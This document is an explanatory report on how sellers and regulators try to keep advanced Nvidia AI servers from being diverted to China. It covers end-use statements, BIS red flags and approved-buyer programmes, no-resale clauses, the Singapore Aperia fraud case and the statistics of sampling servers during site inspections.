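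The government's list is much more open than Nvidia's. BIS publishes the names of approved companies in the EAR, along with which goods they may receive and where. A company that the government refuses can still apply for ordinary licences, and the refusal does not create any new licence requirement. A company that Nvidia turns down has no comparable second way to get Nvidia's chips, unless it can rent computing power from someone else.

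Large companies can lose government approval too. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, and an Intel company in Dalian, from the older part of the programme. The removal took effect 120 days after the rule's publication.

### Whether a data centre can still apply

The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme in January 2025, three months after the programme began. It created two kinds of approval, according to the May 2026 text of BIS's *Part 748*. A "universal" approval allowed a company from the United States or one of certain allied countries to build data centres in most of the world. Other companies could seek a "national" approval, which covered one country and limited the total computing power they could install there. The limit started at 633 million TPP, or about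 5,000 eight-chip H100 servers, and was due to reach 5,064 million TPP, or about 40,000 servers, in 2027.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after BIS stopped enforcing it. Anyone seeking approval during that year would have been applying under provisions that BIS had already promised to repeal.

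In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's changes, which presumably ended the universal and national approvals. The data centre programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, so undoing those changes probably restored its 2024 version. That is an inference from the order of the rules, so an operator should ask BIS to confirm it before preparing an application.

If the 2024 terms are back, the programme now matters to many more buyers, because data centres in the five countries where the November rule introduced a licence requirement could apply. A local operator could get one approval for repeated deliveries instead of a licence for each purchase, provided it could afford the security and reporting and its government gave the assurances. The operator would still have to satisfy Nvidia separately.

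## What does an end-use statement say, and what is it worth?

An end-use statement is a signed declaration in which the buyer states who will use the servers, where and for what. Sellers write their own forms, which differ so much that a company could honestly sign one and not another.

Three published end-use statements differ in length and in how much information the buyer must give. xByte Technologies' *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement*, in use in August 2026, is a two-page form that a Florida reseller gives to buyers of Nvidia products. ASUS's *Appendix Export Control and Sanctions Compliance* contains a longer certification for the server maker's customers. Intel (2017) wrote its form for its products in general, years before the AI chip controls, but buyers must provide more facts on it than on the other two.

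### Who the buyer is and who owns it

xByte asks for the customer's legal name and address, and for the name, title and signature of a representative. Despite the form's title, it has no space for the end user's name, the installation address or the work the servers will do. The buyer makes promises but discloses almost nothing. xByte may collect those facts elsewhere, for example with the order.

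Intel wants the end user's full legal name, address, phone number and website, the installation address if it is different, the products and quantity, and the names of the companies that sell and receive the goods along the way. It rejects forms that contain abbreviations, acronyms or a PO box number. A reviewer can't easily look up an acronym in a company register, and a PO box doesn't show where a server will be installed.

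Intel also asks the buyer to describe its business, how it will use the products and how the two are related. "Research and development" is not a sufficient answer. A reviewer can compare a detailed answer with the company's website and the size of the order.

xByte does not ask about ownership. ASUS requires the buyer to certify that no party on the main US restricted lists owns half or more of it. A buyer that is not the end user must also certify this about the end user, but only to the best of its knowledge, so a buyer that has never asked its customer about shareholders can easily do so.

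ASUS's ownership clause also covers only listed owners. The Tokyo company described earlier, whose parent is in Shenzhen, could truthfully sign it if the parent was on none of the lists. It could probably also sign xByte's whole form truthfully. Yet a seller would need a licence to supply the company with AI servers.

### Where the servers may go and what they may do

A buyer who signs xByte's form promises not to send the products, directly or indirectly, to China, Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a US embargo or comprehensive sanctions. ASUS's form names a few sanctioned places, such as Iran, North Korea and Crimea, but not China. For China, it relies on the buyer's promise to obey the EAR and on references to numbered sections of those rules. One of these is section 744.23, where BIS first put the ownership requirement in 2023, but a buyer would have to look up the section to learn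 that.

All three companies forbid the use of their products for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and for missiles, but they differ on other military work. xByte's form rules out "military" applications, so a contractor to the American armed forces could not honestly sign it as written. ASUS forbids only the military users and uses that the EAR restrict in particular countries, and allows even those with government authorisation. Intel asks yes-or-no questions about whether the buyer is a military, government, defence, aerospace or educational body, and whether its facility does any of a long list of weapons work. A buyer that falsely answers "no" to such a direct question will have trouble claiming later that it misread the form.

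The forms also contain resale terms, which mostly forbid passing the products on in breach of export law.

### Records, later changes and who may sign

xByte requires the buyer to keep records of where the products go and how it uses them, including invoices and shipping documents, and to produce them on request. Another server maker has a broader version of the duty to answer questions. Under Gigabyte's *Export Control Policy*, customers must comply with all its requests for information about the sale and shipment. But records help only if the seller asks to see them.

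Buyers must also report problems. xByte requires them to report any possible violation promptly. ASUS goes further and requires buyers to notify it in writing immediately if they have reason to believe that anything in the certification is untrue, inaccurate or incomplete. That includes a plan that was genuine at signing but changed a year later. A company that lied is unlikely to report itself, so the duty is more useful when an honest buyer discovers a problem with one of its own customers.

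Intel has the strictest rules on signing. The end user must complete the form, and a reseller may not do it for them. A reseller wants the sale and may know little about the customer's plans, so it might fill gaps with guesses. The signer must have authority to sign for the company, and Intel prefers someone from the company's legal or trade compliance staff. A compliance officer is less likely than a salesperson to sign without asking whether the statement is true just to get the hardware.

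Each Intel form covers one transaction, so a company must make a new declaration for every order. Intel warns that the form does not replace a licence where the law requires one. The end user must also agree to on-site checks after delivery.

This is not very expensive for an honest company with one site and a simple ownership structure. It costs more for a company that buys from several sellers and has to reconcile their definitions. If a neocloud can't yet name its customers, it may have to correct a detailed answer about use within months of giving it.

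### What sellers use for advanced AI chips

The ASUS certification excludes products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, the control-list entries for advanced chips and for computers that contain them. It also excludes class 5A002.z, but not 5A992.z, which BIS gives as its example of a class for AI servers. Read literally, the certification could therefore cover some restricted servers, though the omission is probably an oversight.

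ASUS does not appear to publish a form for the excluded classes. It may write separate terms for each sale, or use a form it shows only to customers.

The closest public example comes from Uvation, a reseller. Its *Export Compliance Policy* names Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, among others. The buyer certifies that the hardware will not go to listed restricted countries without the necessary licences, or to any other country for a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Tokyo company could not honestly sign a certification with these terms.

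Uvation also warns that taking hardware out of storage to build a finished system counts as an in-country transfer, which buyers could easily overlook. Its country list is based on the rules of November 2023, so it omits the five countries that the November 2026 rule added. A general promise to obey the law stays current when the rules change, but it gives the buyer less information than a list of countries.

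In its May 2025 guidance, BIS suggested a fuller statement than any of these four companies uses. It would cover:

- each company's role in the sale, and the name and address of the end user
- whether the buyer will use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent, for both the buyer and the end user
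- the export class of every item
- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same duty on to later customers

A buyer that rents out computing power would also attest that it is not letting companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries use that power to train AI models.

### What a signed statement is good for

A detailed statement gives the seller facts to check. If a buyer writes "We will install 64 servers at this address in Johor", the seller could quickly disprove a false claim by calling the data centre. Nobody can test a general promise such as "We will comply with all applicable laws" on the day of the sale. BIS also advises sellers to look for mismatches within the form, such as a phone number from a different country or a line of business that does not fit the order.

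The statement also helps the seller show that it took care. It records what the seller asked and what the customer answered, and a seller can generally believe its customer when there are no red flags. It is much weaker evidence of care if the seller had other reasons for suspicion. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this point to Nvidia in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June. She wrote that Nvidia may need to investigate abnormal circumstances, and asked whether its board had evaluated the company's customer checks since prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro. Warren is a political critic of Nvidia and her letter has no legal force, but it cites BIS guidance.

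These two purposes conflict. A form that contains almost only promises creates a paper record and rarely includes a contradiction that the seller would have to resolve. A seller that mainly wants protection may therefore prefer a vague form, even though catching front companies requires a detailed one.

Finally, a written statement makes it easier to punish a lie. The penalties in the forms are mostly commercial. ASUS can cancel the contract if it reasonably decides that the buyer made a false statement, and xByte can refuse or stop shipments. Neither penalty would matter to a shell company that already has the servers. Criminal law is a bigger threat, including in countries that do not enforce American export controls.

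Singapore is one of those countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does not condone companies that use fraud to get around them. In the ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. Singapore can therefore prosecute a buyer who gets servers by lying to Dell about who will use them, without enforcing American export law.

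### Checking what the buyer signed

A signed end-use statement proves very little by itself, because an honest company and a front company can return identical forms. Asking for a more senior signature does not change that. Requiring a signature may deter some dishonest buyers who fear prosecution, but a determined one will sign. To tell honest buyers from front companies, the seller has to check the answers against something the buyer did not write, such as a company register or confirmation directly from the data centre.

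The eleven warning signs that BIS published in May 2025 are a partial guide to that comparison. The table shows where a seller could find each one.

| Warning sign | Where the seller could find it |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Sales records and the company's date of registration |
| The customer bought some before then, but far more afterwards | Sales records, which one seller may not have in full |
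| The only address is residential, and the order is too big for personal use | The installation address on the statement |
| The customer or the receiving company has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its version in another language | A web search, with a reader of the other language |
| The installation address, headquarters or ultimate parent is unknown, or the customer will not disclose where it is based | Blank or partial answers on the statement |
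| The company named to receive the goods is, for example, a mail centre, freight forwarder or unrelated retailer | The statement and the shipping papers |
| The customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has a similar one | A search of the lists by address as well as by name |
| The end user's premises are really a law office, virtual office or shipping company | A map, a phone call or a visit |
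| The purchaser's address is in a country where advanced chips already need a licence | The address on the statement |
| The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space | A written assurance from the data centre |
| A company that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users are not based in China | The statement, if the seller asks |

A good statement can reveal about half of these directly. The forms from xByte and ASUS would reveal fewer, since neither covers where the servers will be installed or where the ultimate parent is.

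Together, the two signs based on a customer's buying history apply to almost every company that has expanded quickly in AI.

BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers. That is enough power for roughly 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers at about 10 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. BIS is concerned that a site of this size could give Chinese companies enough computing power to train AI models for military or intelligence use.

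A seller that sees a red flag must inquire before shipping. For example, an order for 40 servers might give a law office as the installation address. The buyer might explain that this is its registered office and that the servers are going to a nearby data centre. That is plausible, because many companies are registered at their lawyers' address, but to resolve the red flag the seller would still need the data centre's address, the colocation agreement and confirmation from the data centre that it expects this customer and can power 40 servers.

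If the data centre has never heard of the buyer, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A new signed form with a corrected address would not be enough, because it would come from the same people who gave the wrong one. If the data centre confirms the plan, the sale can go ahead. The seller would be wise to keep both versions of the statement and a note of how it settled the question, since an investigator may ask about the sale years later.

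### The Singapore prosecution

A criminal case in Singapore concerns this kind of false statement. It began with an anonymous tip-off, which the minister said did not come from any government. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day.

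Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, one of a group of Singapore technology companies. The company's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, was charged in the same case in April 2026, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The third man charged in 2025, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

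The main allegation in Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is that Wei, Woon and Lim conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to falsely tell Dell, Supermicro and ASUS that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* describes an earlier charge over an assurance to Supermicro that the goods would go only to the authorised recipient or end users.

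Li's alleged lies concern other parts of a typical form: who is entitled to speak for the buyer and how the servers will be used. Police say he falsely told Supermicro in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company planned to keep the servers and rent them out. Intel's signing rules are meant to prevent false claims about the signer, but they work only if someone at the seller confirms that the person works for the buyer.

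In November 2026 Singapore charged Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies that had allegedly bought servers from Aperia. It also charged Shi Bingzhe, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reported that the companies acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about 22 at a time. Prosecutors say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

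The charges reported so far are:

| Defendant | Charges |
|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud |
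| A-Speed Infotech | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering |

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual, and each money-laundering charge up to 10. Even a modest chance of such a sentence should worry an executive more than a cancelled contract.

Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer at the time asked to see proof of the value. Police later blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million), which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. They also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

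The defendants have not been tried. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported in July that Wei and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. Their lawyers pointed to "regulatory flux" and the difficulty of complying with several countries' rules at once. That argument may have some merit on what a licence required in 2023, but it seems less relevant to whether Aperia planned to use the servers itself, which it should have known under any rules. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

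If the allegations are true, the statements did not stop the sales, because three large server makers accepted false answers over about fifteen months. Police have not said publicly what the suppliers did to verify those answers, so it is hard to tell whether they failed to check or checked and were deceived. The tip-off could have come from a supplier's own staff, but no one outside the investigation knows who sent it.

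The statements may prove more useful in court. Prosecutors have to show that Aperia lied about being the end user. They may be able to do that from its sales to Superphi and NJ Global, without proving where the servers finally went. In March 2025 Shanmugam knew only that servers had gone to Malaysia and might have gone on from there. He could not confirm that they contained chips subject to American export controls.

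A false statement about the destination seems harder to prove. Police were also investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company, over whether servers had left Malaysia, contrary to companies' declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that police could not rely on those declarations alone and needed records from the servers' origin and destination countries. In February, police had concluded that there was too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information during the investigation and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

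A seller holds some of the evidence that police want. The ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help despite repeated requests. A signed statement can support a prosecution abroad only if the company that received it, or that company's government, hands over the records.

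## How do no-resale conditions work?

A no-resale condition is a sale term that forbids the buyer from reselling its servers, either at all or without the seller's authorisation. The aim is to keep the servers with the company that passed the checks, since the next owner may not have passed any. An end-use statement that was true when the buyer signed it can be wrong a year later. For example, a neocloud may decide to sell its servers because it has lost its biggest customer or wants newer chips.

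### What the terms forbid

Some sellers ban resale outright. Under Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025), customers of its online shop agree that they are buying "for your own personal or business use, but not for resale". Sterling's *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2026) require the buyer to declare that it is the end user, and ban leasing as well as resale. Read literally, these terms exclude any neocloud that leases whole machines to its customers. The Malaysian version of Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* (2024) covers purchases for the customer's "own internal use" and refers anyone who wants to resell to separate terms.

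A distributor can't ban resale, because its customers are resellers. Ingram Micro's *Customer Terms of Sale* (2024), for Hong Kong, instead allow only one more sale, with the goods supplied "strictly for resale to end users (who purchase for internal use)" in an authorised territory.

Other sellers forbid only resale that would break export law. A customer of xByte Technologies promises not to pass the products on "unless all U.S. export and sanctions laws are followed". Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) and the end-use certification in ASUS's *Export Control and Sanctions Compliance* have much the same effect. xByte's separate ban on sales to China is stricter than these terms because it makes no exception for sales that BIS has licensed.

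The ASUS document also contains a much more demanding term, which makes distributors responsible for what later buyers do. ASUS includes it because EU law requires exporters of certain goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts. A distributor may not sell the listed goods to Russia, must use its "best efforts" to stop resellers further down the chain from doing so, and must run "an adequate monitoring mechanism" to detect resellers that try. If it fails in any of these three duties, ASUS can end the agreement, claim damages and charge a penalty of up to 10 per cent. The distributor must also tell ASUS immediately about any problems.

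The clause applies only to Russia, and ASUS does not appear to publish an equivalent for China. The end-use statement that BIS suggested for AI chips is milder. A buyer that plans to resell would promise to pass on the EAR's requirements and give the next customer's name and address.

### What buyers of large orders promise

It is unclear whether any of these published terms governs a large order of AI servers. Nvidia's terms apply to its web shop. Any written framework agreement with the customer overrides Dell's terms, and a company spending tens of millions of dollars may well have one. The ASUS certification excludes the main export classes for advanced chips. Supermicro's terms date from almost two years before the chip controls began, and the parties can change them in writing.

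The best public evidence of how these conditions work is the Singapore charge, reported by Singapore Law Watch, that Aperia's executives falsely assured Supermicro about who would receive the servers. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* describes a similar assurance to Dell and Supermicro about servers bought in 2024. If the charges are accurate, at least some large buyers promised not to transfer servers without authorisation, which is much closer to a flat ban than to a promise to obey export law.

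The published accounts leave out most of the details that would matter in a dispute, including whether the promise not to resell was part of the contract or a separate declaration, who could authorise a transfer, and what the server makers could do if a buyer broke the promise. Nvidia's agreements with its server makers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia requires them to restrict resale.

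### What a contract adds to export law

A contract term that forbids only illegal resale adds fairly little, because the law already forbids it. But the term does give the seller a signed record that the buyer knew about the rules, and a contractual reason to stop dealing with a buyer that breaks them.

A flat ban also covers sales that the law allows. Suppose a Japanese-owned neocloud in Osaka sells servers to another Japanese-owned company, which sells them to a third. Neither sale would normally need a licence. If the third company then ships the servers to China illegally, the server maker may have lost track of them when the neocloud sold them. Under a flat ban, the neocloud would have had to ask the server maker for permission before selling, and the server maker could have vetted the buyer.

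Sellers also have a commercial reason to favor outright bans on resale, because used servers compete with new ones. If a seller refuses every resale request, even when it would supply the proposed buyer itself, it is probably protecting its sales.

A contract can also let the seller act on suspicion, whereas prosecutors have to prove that someone broke the law. ABMX's *Terms and Conditions of Sale and Limited Warranty* lets the server maker hold or cancel an order for an export review even after the customer has paid. Without such a term, a seller that withheld paid-for servers because of a rumour might face a claim for breach of contract. The right is most useful when an order is delivered in batches. If the first 50 of 200 servers turn up on a resale site, the seller can hold the rest while it investigates.

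A buyer that promises not to resell while planning to do so is lying to the seller, which a country such as Singapore can prosecute as fraud. But a neocloud that meant to keep its promise and resold only after running out of money has broken its contract, though it probably has not committed fraud.

### What a seller can do about a breach

Ending the contract stops future deliveries, but the buyer owns any servers already delivered. Under Dell's Malaysian terms, ownership passes on delivery. Under Supermicro's standard terms, it passes earlier, when the goods are ready for the carrier to collect. Nvidia reportedly has a right to reclaim chips in some deals, which is a stronger remedy than ending the contract if the buyer still has the chips.

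A seller may struggle to prove damages from a resale because it has usually received the full price. ASUS's Russia clause partly addresses this by listing legal fees and fines from the authorities as losses ASUS can recover. Supermicro's standard terms limit each side's liability to the price of the goods and exclude indirect losses. Dell's terms also cap liability, but not for fraud or wilful misconduct. In every case the seller must still find the buyer, win in court and collect from a company that may have no money left.

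A fixed penalty avoids the argument about losses, but 10 per cent is small next to the possible profit. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price. Taking the lower multiple, and applying ASUS's Russia penalty to a sale in China purely as an illustration:

- American price: $3.4 million ÷ 5 = $680,000
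- extra money from the resale: $3.4 million − $680,000 = $2.72 million
- penalty on one server: 10% × $680,000 = $68,000

At $3.4 million, the top of the price range, the penalty would take about 2.5 per cent of the gain. At the price of about $1 million reported in Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, from April, the gain would be $320,000 and the same penalty would take about a fifth of it.

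ASUS can base the penalty on the value of the whole agreement if that is higher than the price of the diverted goods. Under an agreement for 100 servers at $680,000 each, a distributor that diverted one server would gain $2.72 million and could owe $6.8 million. If it diverted all 100, it would gain $272 million and the penalty would still be $6.8 million. The clause therefore gives an established distributor a strong reason to avoid a single dubious sale, but does little to deter a company set up to divert everything.

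Refusing future orders works in a similar way. A neocloud that needs each new generation of chips depends on keeping its supplier. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026), sellers have told neoclouds that they will supply no chips if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies, although the law does not ban all such rentals. The threat doesn't work on a company that plans to resell once and vanish, because it isn't counting on future orders. Its owners might try to buy again under a new name, but then the approved buyer list is a bigger obstacle than the old contract.

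Loss of support mostly hurts whoever ends up with the servers. Nvidia has said it will not service or support unlawfully diverted systems, according to Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown*. Dell's terms require customers with a service contract to give notice before moving equipment to another site, and Dell can stop the service if the move makes it harder or more expensive to provide. In principle, a buyer should pay less for a server that nobody will repair, which would reduce the reseller's profit. But Tom's Hardware noted in 2025 that the number of unauthorised chips on sale in China suggests buyers and sellers have found ways to maintain them.

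Contract remedies therefore hardly matter to a company that plans to disappear, but criminal charges do, because they still apply to its people after it is gone. Alan Wei of Aperia has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer calls the charges "misconceived". Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei has had to post more than S$1.2 million in bail.

All these remedies work only if the seller wants to use them. In the case involving $2.5 billion of servers, the US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants, who include a co-founder of Supermicro, worked with executives at the buyer to prepare false documents that presented the buyer as the end user, so that the server maker would approve the orders. If this is true, a no-resale promise could not have helped much, because people on the seller's side already knew it was false.

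### Where the contract runs out

A contract generally binds only the companies that agree to it. If a neocloud sells its servers despite a flat ban, the server maker can pursue the neocloud but usually has no contract with the new owner. Nvidia may be unable to sue either the neocloud or the new owner. Dell's Malaysian terms, for example, give no rights to third parties. A server maker can require each buyer to impose the same condition on the next, but this helps only until one buyer leaves it out.

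American export controls still apply after a server is resold. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) says they apply to the hardware "in perpetuity". A third or fourth owner may never have heard of the original sale terms, but still needs a licence wherever the EAR require one. Even a data centre that only provides space for a tenant's servers may face liability for restricted chips on its premises.

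Insolvency is a particular problem because neoclouds often borrow to buy their servers. If one fails, a lender or liquidator will want to sell the machines quickly and for as much as possible. The no-resale condition may still apply to the failed company, but the server maker's main remedy is to claim damages from it, and it can't pay its debts. Supermicro's standard terms give it a lien (a security right) over the goods, but the lien covers only the purchase price, so Supermicro can't use it to block a resale once the buyer has paid.

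BIS's position on such sales is not entirely clear. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, BIS said genuine data centre operators need not stop the "disposal" of equipment they already had, but it did not define "disposal". A liquidator would be unwise to read this as permission to sell servers to a company with a Chinese parent, since BIS confirmed in the same guidance that such a sale needs a licence.

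Owners also need to be able to sell servers for legitimate reasons. TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPU customers 'offloading' chips, selling hard-to-buy excess AI GPU hardware* described owners selling H100 chips after the wait for new ones fell from 8–11 months to 3–4 months and renting reportedly became cheaper. Resale also helps a neocloud pay for its next servers, and a lender will probably lend less, or charge more, if it can't sell the hardware after a default.

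A few large customers have another way to deal with spare capacity. Reuters' *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order* (2025) reported that, until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any computing power that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, fails to sell. CoreWeave therefore has less reason to sell servers when demand falls. A small operator in Johor is unlikely to get such a deal, so a fair no-resale condition would let it sell to a buyer the server maker has vetted and set a deadline for the server maker's decision.

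### Thousands of B300s for sale

The problem became urgent in November 2026, when BIS restricted the rental of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. On 25 November CNBC reported that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, and another source attributed the surge directly to the new rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

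It is not known how many of these offers led to sales, who the sellers were, which countries the chips are in or on what terms the sellers bought them. Many of the sellers may be honest. A company could have bought B300s legally for Chinese customers in October and lost their business a month later. The Next Web reported that B300 rental prices had fallen about 7 per cent in a month, so such a company would have good reason to sell quickly and not to ask the new buyer too many questions.

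Who has to approve a sale depends on the contract, the servers' location and the new owner's parent company. The table assumes that the servers are already installed and that the new owner is not on any restricted list.

| Proposed resale | If the contract bans resale without consent | If the contract bans only illegal resale |
|---|---|---|
| In Japan, to a Japanese-owned company | The original seller | Usually nobody |
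| In Malaysia, to a Malaysian-owned company | The original seller and BIS | BIS |
| In Malaysia, to an American-owned company | The original seller, with a report to BIS | Nobody, but with a report to BIS |
| In either country, to a company with a Chinese parent | The original seller and BIS | BIS |

The Malaysian sales count as in-country transfers. The table omits Nvidia because no public rule requires its approval for a resale, though its contracts may. If the servers are still on order, the owner would be selling its place in the delivery queue. Dell's Malaysian terms require Dell's written consent for that, which it may not unreasonably withhold. The new buyer would presumably have to pass the usual checks before delivery.

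The contract matters most in Japan, where it may be the only thing that requires an owner to ask anyone before reselling. In Malaysia, the November rule now has much the same effect on owners who obey it. CNBC's sources did not indicate whether the sellers had asked for consent, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Less than a week later, Amir (2026) reported in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* that the reseller was offering the servers to Russian buyers. Export law and all the resale terms described here would forbid that sale without a licence. But if the reseller got the servers from an earlier owner, it may never have agreed to any of those terms. The server maker's best response might be to use the serial numbers to identify the original customer, and to ask that customer what happened before sending it anything else.

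## What do inspectors check on site?

A server maker can enforce a no-resale condition only if it finds out that the servers are gone, and the simplest way to check is to send an inspector. Inspectors also visit before a sale to see whether the buyer's data centre matches its paperwork. Nvidia, the server makers and BIS all make such visits, with different powers and for different reasons.

### Before the sale

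An inspector who visits before the sale checks whether the site exists and could run the servers on order. The 64 H100 servers for Johor, for example, would draw roughly 650 kilowatts, not counting cooling, so the inspector would look at the building's electricity supply and ask how much of it other tenants already use.

Cooling is harder to provide than floor space. If the buyer puts four servers in each rack (the metal cabinet that holds them), it needs 16 racks with about 40 kilowatts of cooling each. Many older data centres can cool only 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack. A building at the upper end of that range could still house the order with one server per rack, but the buyer would then need 64 racks. The buyer's colocation agreement should show that it has rented that many.

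The inspector also compares people's answers with the documents. The site manager should know the customer's name, the delivery date and how much power the customer has reserved. It helps to ask when the buyer isn't in the room. A wrong date may have an innocent explanation, since building work often runs late.

A neocloud may order servers before its building is ready, because the servers take months to arrive and the building takes months to finish. An inspector who visits at that stage sees a construction site, which shows that somebody is building a data centre but not that these servers will end up in it.

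According to Tamim, server makers send engineers mainly for larger projects. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia sent field inspectors during its 2026 review of Asian customers, but it is unclear how many sites they visited.

Nvidia says its checks before a sale have stopped smugglers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia responded that the buyers had not passed its checks and got no chips from it. This is some evidence that the checks work against outsiders, although it comes from the company that runs them. It doesn't show whether a site visit, an interview or a document exposed the buyers.

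### After delivery

Nvidia calls its later visits post-shipment verifications. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would continue these visits to customer sites to ensure that products "remain where they are permitted to be". It did not say how many visits it makes or how it chooses the sites. It also announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its location software, which could reduce the need for inspectors to travel.

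Nvidia often has no contract with the company it wants to visit, because that company bought its servers from someone else. Nvidia may then have no legal right to enter the building, but a neocloud that wants more chips will find it hard to refuse a visit.

A server maker can more easily insist on inspections because it can write a right of inspection into the sale. Intel's end-use form, for instance, requires the end user to agree to checks after delivery. The server maker also has the delivery records, so its auditors know which machines they should find.

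These audits have sometimes begun at Nvidia's request. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in South-East Asia, after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China. A customer's behaviour can also prompt an audit, as prosecutors say a sudden rise in orders did at Supermicro.

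### End-use checks by BIS

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It makes some before deciding on a licence application and others after delivery. American officials, often export control officers based at embassies, carry out the checks. They have no police powers abroad, so they need the cooperation of the host government and the company.

If BIS cannot verify a company, for example because the company refuses a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Sellers then cannot use licence exceptions to supply the company, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can begin the process of adding a company to the list if the host government has blocked a check for 60 days. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, the company may go on the Entity List.

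A licence application, a tip-off or an odd pattern in export records can prompt a check. Until November 2026, however, most sales of AI servers to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so there was no application to prompt one. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia did not produce an American export declaration either. The new licences and monthly reports should give BIS a much better list of addresses to inspect.

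BIS's annual reports to Congress list roughly a thousand or more end-use checks in a typical recent year. That total covers all controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so it is a poor guide to how often officials visit AI data centres. BIS also has few officers abroad to make the visits.

### How many servers an inspector needs to check

At a large site an inspector will usually check a sample. Suppose a fifth of the servers have gone, leaving empty spaces. The inspector picks 14 servers at random from the seller's delivery list and asks to see each one. Each pick has an 80 per cent chance of landing on a server that is still there, so the chance that all 14 do is:

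0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

The inspector therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the site makes little difference. With 64 servers, 13 of them missing, the chance is about 97 per cent, because the inspector doesn't pick the same machine twice. With 5,000 servers it is still about 96 per cent.

The sample has to come from the delivery list, because an inspector who walks along the racks and picks 14 machines can't pick a missing one. If the host decides which room to show, the calculation no longer applies.

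The result also depends on the inspector recognising a missing server. Suppose a replica stands in for each one, and the inspector spots a replica only one time in ten. The chance that any single check exposes the problem falls to:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The chance that 14 checks expose it is then:

1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25

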